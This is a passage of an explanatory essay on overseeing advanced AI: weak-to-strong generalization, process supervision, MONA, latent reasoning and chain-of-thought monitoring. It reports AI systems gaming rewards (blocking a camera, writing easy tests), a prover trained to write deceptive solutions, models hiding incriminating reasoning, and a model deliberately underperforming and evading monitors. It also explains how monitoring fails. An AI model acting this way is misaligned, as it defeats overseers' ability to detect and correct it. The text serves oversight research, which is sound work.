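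The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. In a simplified experiment, the student could use every feature a language model had computed for a question, while the supervisor could use only some of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and it gained little. Burns and colleagues then trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's error rate, and it became much more accurate than its labels. A student is thus most likely to learn systematic errors, which also cause trouble for judges in debate.

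The effect also depends on when training stops. When the gap was wide, the large model's accuracy often rose, then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment, as in debate training, requires correct answers to check against.

### Why the 2023 results may be too optimistic

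Burns and colleagues warn that their models' pretraining data probably included examples of people doing the same tasks. It very likely included simple science questions like those in one of the language tasks, and it did include chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. A superhuman system might learn its most important skills without human demonstrations, and those skills may be harder to elicit. The DINO experiment partly addresses this concern, because its networks had learned only from unlabelled images.

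Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors' mistakes. The large models in the experiment had not been trained to predict small models' answers, whereas a superhuman model trained on human writing would be very good at predicting what people would say. To test an extreme case, they added a sentence to each question that gave the small model's answer, so that the large model could copy it. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

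These warnings have opposite implications for a successor that had not learned from human writing. All its skills would be the kind that Burns and colleagues expect to be hard to bring out. But it would also know little about how people think, so it would have more trouble predicting and copying their mistakes.

A large model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels could still learn any mistake that follows a simple pattern. When Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, the large model quickly learned to reproduce the errors. A robot controller might similarly learn that people approve of slow movements, even when moving slowly is dangerous.

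### What the student needs in theory

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how much a student improves on its supervisor under certain conditions. In their analysis, a model has a fixed representation, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and a simple final step, which turns that list into a prediction. Only the final step learns from the weak labels. If *E* is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, then

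*E*(student, truth) ≤ *E*(supervisor, truth) − *E*(student, supervisor).

The last term is the misfit, the distance between the trained student and the labels it learned from. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. A student that can reproduce its supervisor exactly has a misfit of zero, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. This agrees with what Burns and colleagues found when they made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy.

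The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The predictions available to the student form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also available. Training picks the student's point, the one in this set nearest to the supervisor's labels. If the truth is also in the set, the lines from the student's point to the truth and to the supervisor's labels meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the truth is closer to the student's point than to the supervisor's labels.

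The truth is in the set only if a simple final step can get the right answers from the student's representation. If the best available answers are slightly wrong, the guarantee weakens. The proof doesn't depend on language or human data. In the experiments of Charikar and colleagues, some of which involved predicting molecular properties, the gain closely matched the misfit. They also found that with little data, a less expressive model could form the better representation, so the stronger model in this sense isn't always the larger one.

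According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), by Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, the student copies only the supervisor's mistakes that its own main features can express. A system with unfamiliar features might therefore not copy some human mistakes that a language model would.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, relies on a condition called expansion, in which examples with wrong labels have many neighbours with correct labels. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog" but most similar photographs are labelled "cat". A student that treats similar photographs alike will correct the mistake, and can also label examples that the supervisor skipped. Yao and colleagues argue that this kind of condition depends on pretraining, because the student must already treat the right examples as similar. A planning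 system may treat two transit plans with equal travel times as similar even if people consider only one of them fair.

Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't always require pretraining. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can outperform its teacher simply because it is larger. Both networks had two layers, and only the upper one learned, while the lower one was random. The student had many more units and learned only from the teacher's labels. Medvedev and colleagues also proved limits on how far such a student can surpass its teacher. The student still has a representation to work with, since a large collection of random features can express many patterns.

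Yao and colleagues explain why size alone may not be enough for harder concepts. In their model, the student has to find one direction in a space with *d* dimensions, and the concept has no simple trend to guide the search. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to the target, with a correlation of typically about 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. If the number of training examples grows only in proportion to *d*, a student that starts this way learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels, so it can't overtake a supervisor who does better than chance.

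They represent pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the target, weak labels can move the student closer. The proof guarantees this only if the starting direction is within a limit of about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the target, depending on the type of network, but in simulations a starting direction as far as 50 degrees away could be enough. Any unlabelled data would do, as long as they vary most in a direction that matters for the task.

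### When the effect appears during pretraining

Yao and colleagues also tested real language models at many stages of pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, which each have roughly seven billion parameters. A model with about one billion parameters labelled pairs of answers by which was more helpful or less harmful, and each saved version then learned from these labels.

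Roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia failed to outperform their supervisor. Later versions did, and then their accuracy levelled off. Success correlated strongly with how well a linear probe could read the concept from the model before it was trained on any weak labels. For Pythia and harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the results. Probe accuracy also predicted success better than how well the model predicted text.

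Part of this relationship follows from the experiment's design. Yao and colleagues froze each saved version and trained only a final linear layer on the weak labels, so an early version could not develop the features it lacked. A linear probe is also a final layer on a frozen network. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, retrained the whole network in their main language experiments.

The experiment shows that a student that can't build new features needs to have the right ones already. Both models had learned only from text, so the experiment can't show that those features have to come from human writing. The students were also only about seven times as large as their supervisors, so it is unclear how well the effect holds across wide gaps in ability.

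### Useful representations without human writing

Weak-to-strong generalization on difficult concepts thus seems to require a representation in which the supervisor's concept is simple. Language models learn such a representation from human writing, but the DINO networks learned one from photographs. A successor that learned from video, sensor data or its own experiments could also have one, at least for some concepts.

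The concepts learned by a system that isn't a language model would depend on what it needed to distinguish during training. Suppose a system learns to plan transit by running simulated cities and is rewarded for shorter journeys. It will probably represent waiting times, delays and crowding, so a modest number of imperfect labels might be enough to teach it which plans people consider too crowded.

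Now suppose that people label plans as fair or unfair to poorer districts, but the simulation contains no information about income. The system would have had no reason to represent this difference, so it would have to fit the labels with something it does represent, such as distance from the city centre. If the supervisors also tended to confuse poor districts with distant ones, the system would learn their mistake.

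A system trained only by its own experience would also lack the many examples in human writing of people calling a remark misleading or a decision careless. It might not represent whether a statement is true, because it would never have encountered statements. Game-playing systems do develop some concepts that people share, but those concepts help to win games, and honesty may not help to get a simulated reward. Burns and colleagues' plan assumes that concepts such as honesty will be natural to future systems, which they list as one of several assumptions that may turn out to be false.

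Developers could try to teach a system a missing concept by giving it correct labels on cases that people can judge easily, but it would then have to apply the concept to harder cases. Burns and colleagues tried this in chess by training models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. The models improved on the full set of puzzles, but on those rated 2000 or higher they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. Preliminary results on language tasks were more encouraging. Given the chess result, a system that starts with no concept of fairness may also need labels on hard cases, which people struggle to judge.

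Pretraining may also have helped debate training succeed. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Alice became better at mathematics than the judge even without a critic, perhaps partly because it had learned mathematics in pretraining. A system without that background would probably copy more of the judge's mistakes, and its developers would need a more accurate judge to get the same result.

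## Process supervision and the need for separable steps

Process supervision has people judge each step of a system's work. People can usually judge a short piece of work more accurately than a long one, so this method may give developers the more accurate supervision they need. Language models suit this method because they write out their reasoning. A robot controller or a system that designs molecules may produce no steps that a person could judge.

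### The safety argument for judging steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun, who argued for process supervision on behalf of Ought in 2022, point out that people often trust things they have never seen work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched very similar telescopes succeed.

Judging the plan is most useful when results come too late to learn from. Developers can easily collect data on what happens 30 minutes after a decision, but not 30 years after. Judging steps also removes a motive for cheating. A system rewarded for results may learn to compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easiest way to get good measurements. If it is rewarded for its steps instead, it gains nothing from tampering unless the supervisor approves the step that does it.

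The argument assumes that someone can divide a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, as amplification also requires. Ought expects developers to be tempted to give up this division. They can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together on that measure, but then people can no longer interpret the parts separately. Image recognition and language processing both began with structured systems, and networks trained on results later replaced them.

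A reader of Ought's post doubted that developers would resist this temptation, but suggested that modular designs might survive because they are cheaper. A robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general action network, and many products could share the cost of training both. The networks would exchange a representation of the objects in view, so a person might be able to check the robot's work at that point.

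Separate parts don't guarantee this, however. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has three networks. One turns observations into internal states, another predicts the next state, and the third evaluates states and suggests moves. Because DeepMind trained all three together for reward, the states need not represent anything a person would recognise. A successor that planned with a learned model of the world could have the same problem.

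### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared process and outcome supervision on school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They measured how often a language model's final answer was wrong, and how often a right answer came from reasoning with at least one mistake. They reported the two separately because checking answers against a key doesn't reveal bad reasoning behind right ones.

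The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. A majority vote or a reward model then decided which one to submit.

| How the model learned | What chose the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
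| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but much more faulty reasoning. Adding a reward model reduced both wrong answers and faulty reasoning, by similar amounts whether it had learned from answers or from steps. The answer-trained reward model's scores even agreed better with people's judgments of the steps than with the labels it had learned from.

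Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their problems. In school mathematics, sound steps usually lead to the right answer and unsound ones usually don't, so a network can predict whether an answer is right by learning to recognise sound steps. The same method could fail for a transit planner that can earn high ratings by manipulating its users.

The step labels came from people who had a correct solution in front of them. They marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and every step from that point on counted as incorrect. Even so, they often disagreed, and the 19.8% in the table is an average. Both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions that reached the right answer, and at least one rater did in 31.7%. If people disagree this much about school mathematics, their labels for the steps of a scientific argument may be much noisier.

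OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. Given 1,860 solutions to each test problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. This is good evidence that step labels help to choose between solutions. But the researchers didn't train the solution-writing model to score well with the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained that way would learn to exploit the reward model.

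### What a labeller needs from four lines

Suppose a bus makes six trips a day with 40 passengers on each. A ticket costs 2 euros, and running the bus costs 300 euros a day. A model works out the profit over five days.

1. 6 × 40 = 240 passengers a day.
2. 240 × 2 = 480 euros in fares.
3. 480 − 300 = 180 euros of profit a day.
4. 180 × 5 = 900 euros.

If the model had written 230 in the first line and "230 × 2 = 480" in the second, the two mistakes would have cancelled out. Outcome supervision would have given this solution full reward, while a labeller checking each line would have stopped at the first mistake.

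The labeller can do this only because the lines divide the work at sensible points. If software cut the text after eleven characters, the first piece would be "6 × 40 = 24", which is false. If the model wrote only "The profit is 900 euros", the labeller would have a single step to judge, which would be outcome supervision again.

The division can also affect the score. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), the score of a solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct:

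score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ.

If a reward model gives each of four steps a 95% probability of being correct, multiplying them gives the solution a score of 81%. If the same reasoning were split into eight steps and each still got 95%, the score would fall to 66%. A well-calibrated reward model would give the shorter steps higher probabilities, but one that always assigns each step some minimum chance of error will favour short solutions.

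A person must also be able to judge each step without redoing the whole task. To check the third line, the labeller needs only the second line and the cost of running the bus. A four-line logic proof in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) is even easier to check because it gives a reason for each line, such as the earlier lines it follows from. In a transit plan, however, whether an early choice of route was sensible may depend on stops chosen much later.

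*VersaPRM* (2025) labels a step as good only if it can be verified by common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that takes a lot of effort to verify counts as bad, even if it is correct. This discourages a model from reasoning in ways people can't follow, but it also limits the model to steps that the labeller can check. Helpers or a debate opponent could enable the labeller to check harder steps.

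Finally, the written lines have to reflect how the model reached its answer. The model might instead have remembered the answer from a similar problem and added the four lines as an explanation, and the labeller couldn't tell from the text that this had happened. Training on the labels would then improve the model's explanations without changing how it finds answers.

### Automatic labels and their limits

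Labelling steps by hand is slow and expensive, as *MM-PRM* (2025) points out, so many researchers now estimate the labels automatically. To score the second line of the bus problem, for example, a program has the model continue from that line 20 times. If 15 of the continuations reach 900, the line scores 0.75.

No person has to understand the step, so the same method could in principle work without language. A program could put a simulated robot in the same position 20 times and count how often it finishes the task. It could also restart a latent reasoning model from one of its internal states. It is often unclear whether an AI agent's action is correct when judged by itself, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes researchers estimating step rewards from eventual outcomes.

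But a score of this kind rewards whatever leads to the measured result. If a robot gets a higher score by covering a sensor, that will count as a good step. Automatic labels may make step rewards possible for almost any architecture, but they provide much less of the protection that Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted, because nobody has judged whether the step makes sense.

In 2017, people directly judged short stretches of action by comparing clips of robots and games. Elapsed time determined where each clip began and ended, which was good enough for a backflip but perhaps not for the game Qbert.

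Most recent work is still about text. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on step-level reward models still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. A system that looks up documents as it works is harder to supervise, because someone must check both its reasoning and whether the documents support it. *BioPRM* (2026) moves closer to physical work by judging both the individual steps of a biology lab protocol and the whole protocol. It judges the written instructions, so it wouldn't detect a robot carrying out a correct instruction badly.

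Step-level reward models have not been reliable even in mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that they typically failed on problems harder than those in two standard collections, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step-level reward scores can exploit errors in the scores without reasoning any better, and that using the scores naively as the main reward is problematic.

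*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a declared description of its inputs and outputs. Persuasion has no effect on such a check, which needs no labels or natural language. It could confirm, for example, that a planning module had produced a valid timetable. A person would still have to judge whether the timetable treats poorer districts fairly.

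### Rewarding one action at a time

A system can also cheat through a series of steps that each look harmless. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to prevent this in *MONA* (2025), whose title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to prepare a trick long before the trick pays off. In this method, each action earns only

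*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only as far as the overseer sees the value of doing so.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on language models and in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. The agent earned reward for pushing boxes into a hole, although the designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera was supposed to end the task when it detected a box going in. An agent trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera's view before pushing in multiple boxes, but one trained with the new method did not.

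Suppose there are three boxes, each worth one point. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately but raises the total from one point to three, so ordinary training reinforces it. Under the new method, the later points don't count towards the decision to block the camera. The only reward for that decision is the overseer's approval, and an overseer who sees no good reason to block the camera will give little.

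In one of the language model experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. When training did not reward the choice of tests for the program's later success, the model had no incentive to make them easy.

The gridworld result is relevant to other architectures because the agent wrote no reasoning. Its steps were its actions, and the simulation determined where one ended and the next began. The overseer therefore needs to know whether an action is a good idea, but doesn't need to read the agent's thoughts. Actions are easy to judge when the agent is moving a box on a grid. A real robot might send its motors hundreds of commands a second, and its developers would have to group them into larger actions, such as picking up a box, before anyone could judge them.

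Larger steps leave more room for cheating within a single step, and the method doesn't prevent that. *MONA* presents this as a worthwhile tradeoff because single-step reward hacking is easier to address. However, the system can't learn from its rewards to make a clever early move if the overseer doesn't see its value. The method also limits only the planning that results from this training, so a successor with a built-in planner could still look many steps ahead unless its developers restricted the planner too.

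### Why developers hide reasoning from graders

Process supervision of written reasoning conflicts with a precaution that OpenAI now recommends in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 29, 2026. Its guidelines for reinforcement learning say that automated graders, the models that score other models' work during training, should not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

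If a grader rewards reasoning that sounds well-intentioned, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway, which would make its reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Rewarding the written steps can therefore weaken their connection to the model's real computation, and process supervision depends on that connection.

Developers sometimes expose a model's chain of thought to graders by accident. This happened in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis. Grading the reasoning therefore risks making a model harder to monitor, but doesn't always do so.

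Graders who can't see a model's chain of thought can still check the working it includes in its answer. In the 2022 experiments on school mathematics, the written steps were the answer, and there was no separate private reasoning to protect. In Google DeepMind's debate training, the judge already reads Alice's solution but not her private reasoning. Reading only the solution may be enough for a mathematical proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But with a transit plan, a model could choose a route to favour one contractor and then write a sound argument for it that never mentions the contractor.

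Graders can also score an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs or the files it changes, without reading its reasoning. This is the part of process supervision that could most easily be applied to a successor without a chain of thought, as long as people could understand the successor's actions.

The chain of thought remains available for monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. This monitoring produces no training signal, so it is no longer process supervision. If developers repeatedly discarded models whose reasoning set off alarms, they might also select for models that hide such reasoning. Monitoring also needs enough text to read, and that text could become scarcer after a recent change that lets OpenAI's models think longer before writing each token,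 as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports.

Ought's original proposal partly avoids this conflict. It divides the work among separate components, each with its own task, instead of asking one model to describe its reasoning. If each component receives only the written output of the previous one, that output has to contain whatever the next component uses. The components might still pass hidden messages in the text, but Ought expects less risk of hidden knowledge if each has limited computing power and memory. A successor built this way could suit process supervision better than today's language models, even if most of its components were not language models.

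## Oversight of systems that do not reason or answer in readable language

People may not understand a system's answers and arguments, or they may not understand the private reasoning behind them. Debate needs only readable arguments, so in Google DeepMind's training runs Alice could have done her private thinking in any form.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* makes the same distinction. It calls a solution legible if people can tell whether it is correct. A model can produce legible solutions without explaining how it actually reasoned, and vice versa.

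A change of architecture could therefore make a system's reasoning unreadable but leave its answers readable, or the reverse. For example, a language model that reasons in vectors can still write a clear proof, while a robot might write out its plan in English and then send its motors thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret.

### How latent reasoning works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. It converts this list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and takes it as its next input. A chain of thought is a long series of these tokens.

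In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 in stages to reason without converting its hidden states into tokens. Their method, Coconut, feeds each hidden state back into the model as the next input. They call each of these states a continuous thought. After a fixed number of them, the model goes back to writing text.

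1. The model learns from problems with fully written solutions.
2. One or two continuous thoughts replace the first written step, and the model learns to predict the remaining text.
3. Continuous thoughts replace the next step too, and so on until no written steps are left.

In the bus problem, for example, the line "6 × 40 = 240 passengers a day" would disappear first. The continuous thought that replaces it only has to help the model write what comes next. Training never compares the thought with the missing line, so it may contain something quite different from what a person would have written.

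The table shows the model's accuracy on school mathematics and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of made-up categories.

| How the model reasoned | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| No steps | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Continuous thoughts, without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
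| Meaningless pause tokens, with the stages | 24.1% | 96.6% |

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to the model's ability to keep several paths open at once. When they made the model write after its first continuous thought, the most probable category got only 33%. After the second thought, a category on a different branch got 87%. But a model with identical pause tokens in place of the thoughts did almost as well, so most of the gain on these puzzles came from the staged training. In mathematics the continuous thoughts helped somewhat, but written steps worked better.

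Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that reasons in a loop before it writes each token. Its first layers turn the text into vectors, *e*. A middle block of four layers then updates a hidden state again and again,

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁),

starting from random numbers, and the last layers turn the final state into a token. The model has only eight layers, but with 32 loops the computation is as deep as in a network with 132. A token from its vocabulary of 65,536 can carry at most 16 bits of information, whereas the hidden state at each position consists of 5,280 numbers.

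This model solved none of a set of school mathematics problems with one loop and 34.8% with 32 loops, or 42.1% under more lenient marking. It also wrote out its steps in this test, so the loops added hidden reasoning to the written reasoning. Geiping and colleagues hope that latent reasoning will capture thinking that "defies" words, such as spatial thinking, physical intuition and the planning of movements. Robot developers would want these abilities, but decisions that rely on them would be the hardest to justify to a judge in text.

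According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each additional loop in latent reasoning is another full pass through the shared layers, which slows the model down and, in standard implementations, uses more memory. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could reuse the same memory for different loops with little loss of quality, so the extra memory use may be avoidable.

### Reading the vectors

Continuous thoughts have no built-in translation into words. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a study of how to detect misaligned reasoning in models that use them, says this makes them both efficient and dangerous. They may still have a structure that researchers can find. When Hao and colleagues converted some of their model's first continuous thoughts into tokens, they often got intermediate results of the calculation.

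*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) goes further and describes the vectors as "steerable, semantic reasoning blueprints". The researchers used probes to find meaningful directions in the hidden states, then moved the states along those directions, and the models reasoned better without further training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the directions affect the answers. The title of another study of these models, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), warns that a pattern in the vectors can be real and yet play no part in producing the answer.

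These models were small. *Unlocking the Black Box* tested models with up to eight billion parameters, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used GPT-2 and models with about one billion and four billion parameters.

They had also learned their latent reasoning from written reasoning. Coconut's training starts from written solutions, and the method failed without them. A related method called CODI trains a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its steps, so the model learns to follow the same order. It is therefore not surprising if researchers can recognise human steps in such a model. A system that had never seen a written solution might have no similar steps.

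### How far developers can rely on the chain of thought

Most of today's leading models still write down much of their reasoning, and developers use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons why this can work.

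Overseers can learn about a language model's reasoning from the text it writes for two reasons. First, some reasoning has to be written down. In a standard Transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and the results of the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only as written tokens. A line of reasoning with more consecutive steps than the network has layers must therefore pass through the text at some point. Second, models often think aloud even when they don't have to. Models that misbehave have sometimes stated their intention openly, and monitors that read this text can catch cases that monitors of actions alone would miss.

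Propensity is the weaker basis for monitoring, because a model might stop reasoning in text or learn that someone is reading it. Necessity holds only for hard tasks, and it guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text, which might leave out the incriminating part. The model might also, in principle, use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think that pretraining on human writing makes this unlikely in current models. They also warn that extensive training on results alone could weaken the tendency to use words in their ordinary sense, since it doesn't reward a model for being understandable.

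A looped model has less need to write out its reasoning. If it can run through its middle layers 32 times before each token, it can reason for much longer without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues name such architectures as a threat to monitoring. They suggest that developers weigh the loss of monitorability when deciding whether to adopt a new architecture, and document their decision if they release the model.

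Developers also need to notice when monitoring gets worse. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate how easily a reader can follow the reasoning and how much of the reasoning needed for the answer is written out. These ratings are easy to collect, but they don't test whether the text reflects what the monitored model did.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for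 its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. It saw no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, which it takes as a sign that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the distinction Korbak and colleagues make, because models need to write out their reasoning only for harder tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor and, in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. However, if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a less revealing chain would also have reduced their number.

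Other measurements have the same weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model thinks about how it will be graded or monitored instead of just doing the task, but OpenAI counts such thoughts only when they appear in the chain of thought. If a model began to have them only in its hidden states, it would appear to have stopped having them.

The cause of the decline is less clear. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, the kind of loop that Geiping and colleagues built, and that this made its reasoning less readable. This fits Understanding AI's report that OpenAI's models can now compute for longer before producing each token. But OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention the architecture or give a cause, and changes in training could have had the same effect. The decline is good evidence that developers can't count on reasoning staying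 readable from one generation of models to the next, but it tells us little about how loops affect readability.

The decline in readable reasoning mainly affects debate by removing one way to notice exploration hacking. If a critic were holding back a certain kind of objection, its chain of thought might show this, but its critiques would look normal.

### Systems that output actions or predictions

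David Silver and Richard Sutton expect AI to move further from human language. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that agents will increasingly learn from their own interaction with the world, because human data can't take them much beyond what people already know. They doubt that human language is the best medium for thought and expect such agents to find more efficient ones, perhaps using continuous computations. They also point out that an agent trained to imitate human reasoning may copy its errors.

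The evidence on latent reasoning supports only part of this argument. Coconut used about a third as many tokens as written reasoning in mathematics, so words seem inefficient for reasoning. But when Hao and colleagues trained the model to develop continuous thoughts without written examples, it did no better than a model that didn't reason at all. They used GPT-2, and a larger agent with more experience might succeed. MuZero already plans in internal states that need not mean anything to a person, though it does so in games with clear rules.

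OpenAI trained an agent to play the video game Minecraft using many videos of people playing and a small amount of labelled data. The agent outputs keypresses and mouse movements, so a judge would have to evaluate those rather than written answers. With further training, the agent learned to make diamond tools, which takes a skilled player over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

The Minecraft agent took 20 actions a second. A person could judge whether it was playing well from the video, but not from a list of its mouse movements, because the video showed trees, tools and animals, and the agent had learned from human players and pursued goals that other players would recognise. If an agent had learned only from its own experience, the purpose of its actions might be much less obvious.

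Other systems predict what will happen next. In a talk announced as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Paul Christiano gave the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. To do this well, the model may have to work out where the objects are and how fast they are moving, although it is asked only for a picture. A judge may want to know about the objects but sees only the picture.

Developers could give a judge a readable account of such a system by training it to write checkable answers, showing the judge its actions and their consequences, or training a separate model to translate its internal states.

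### Training a model to write checkable answers

A system that can write may be able to learn to write in a way that people can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* tested this on school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. Over several rounds of training, a strong model, the prover, wrote solutions for a weaker verifier pretrained with about a thousandth as much computation.

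1. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct.
2. The prover received one of two instructions for each problem. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for wrong ones that the verifier found convincing.
3. The new solutions went into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick would not work again.

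In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied 3 by 5 to get Shawna's age, which made the father 75. The rest of the solution was correct, so a reader had to compare each line with the question to find the mistake.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also describes a prover trained on correct answers alone. The prover's solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution made nearly twice as many errors with these solutions as with less optimised ones. Solutions from the helpful prover stayed as easy to check as they had been before training.

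This readability came with lower accuracy. The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the prover trained on correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their final accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. The researchers call this difference the legibility tax. Developers under commercial pressure may not want to accept it, especially if users care more about the answer than about the working.

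The sneaky role seems to matter. In a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed, the prover had no assigned role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool, but people were no better at judging the solutions. The gap in computation between the two models also matters. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. A verifier the same size as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

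The reward in these experiments depends on the written solution and not on how the prover found it, so the method should also work on a model that reasons in vectors, provided it can write. Its other requirements are harder to transfer. The verifier learned from problems with known answers, and the method needs a subject in which people can justify a conclusion in words. The researchers mention face recognition as a counterexample, because people recognise faces easily but can't explain how they know whose face it is.

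Legibility has another meaning in robotics, where a robot's movements are legible if an observer can tell its goal from them. For instance, a robot reaching for one of two cups could swing its arm towards that cup early, even if a straighter path would be faster. Developers could reward such movements without using any language. But the movements would show only the robot's immediate goal, and a judge might also need to know why it was reaching for the cup.

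### Judging actions and their consequences

Judges who can see what an agent does can evaluate it without understanding its output. A judge of the Minecraft agent can ignore the 24,000 keypresses and check whether the agent has a diamond tool at the end. In 2017, people trained simulated robots by comparing clips of their movements. MONA's overseer approved or rejected an agent's moves on a grid.

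Long tasks make this harder. At 20 actions a second, a two-second clip covers 40 actions, and a complete attempt at making a diamond tool would fill 600 clips. Many of these would show someone digging, and a judge couldn't tell whether it was a good place to dig. Software could group the keypresses into events such as felling a tree, but the developers would have to know in advance which events matter. An opponent could help by pointing the judge to the few clips where something went wrong.

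Actions also reveal less than reasoning does, so monitoring only actions misses some misbehaviour. But Korbak and colleagues note that some harmful actions may need little reasoning, so developers have to monitor actions anyway.

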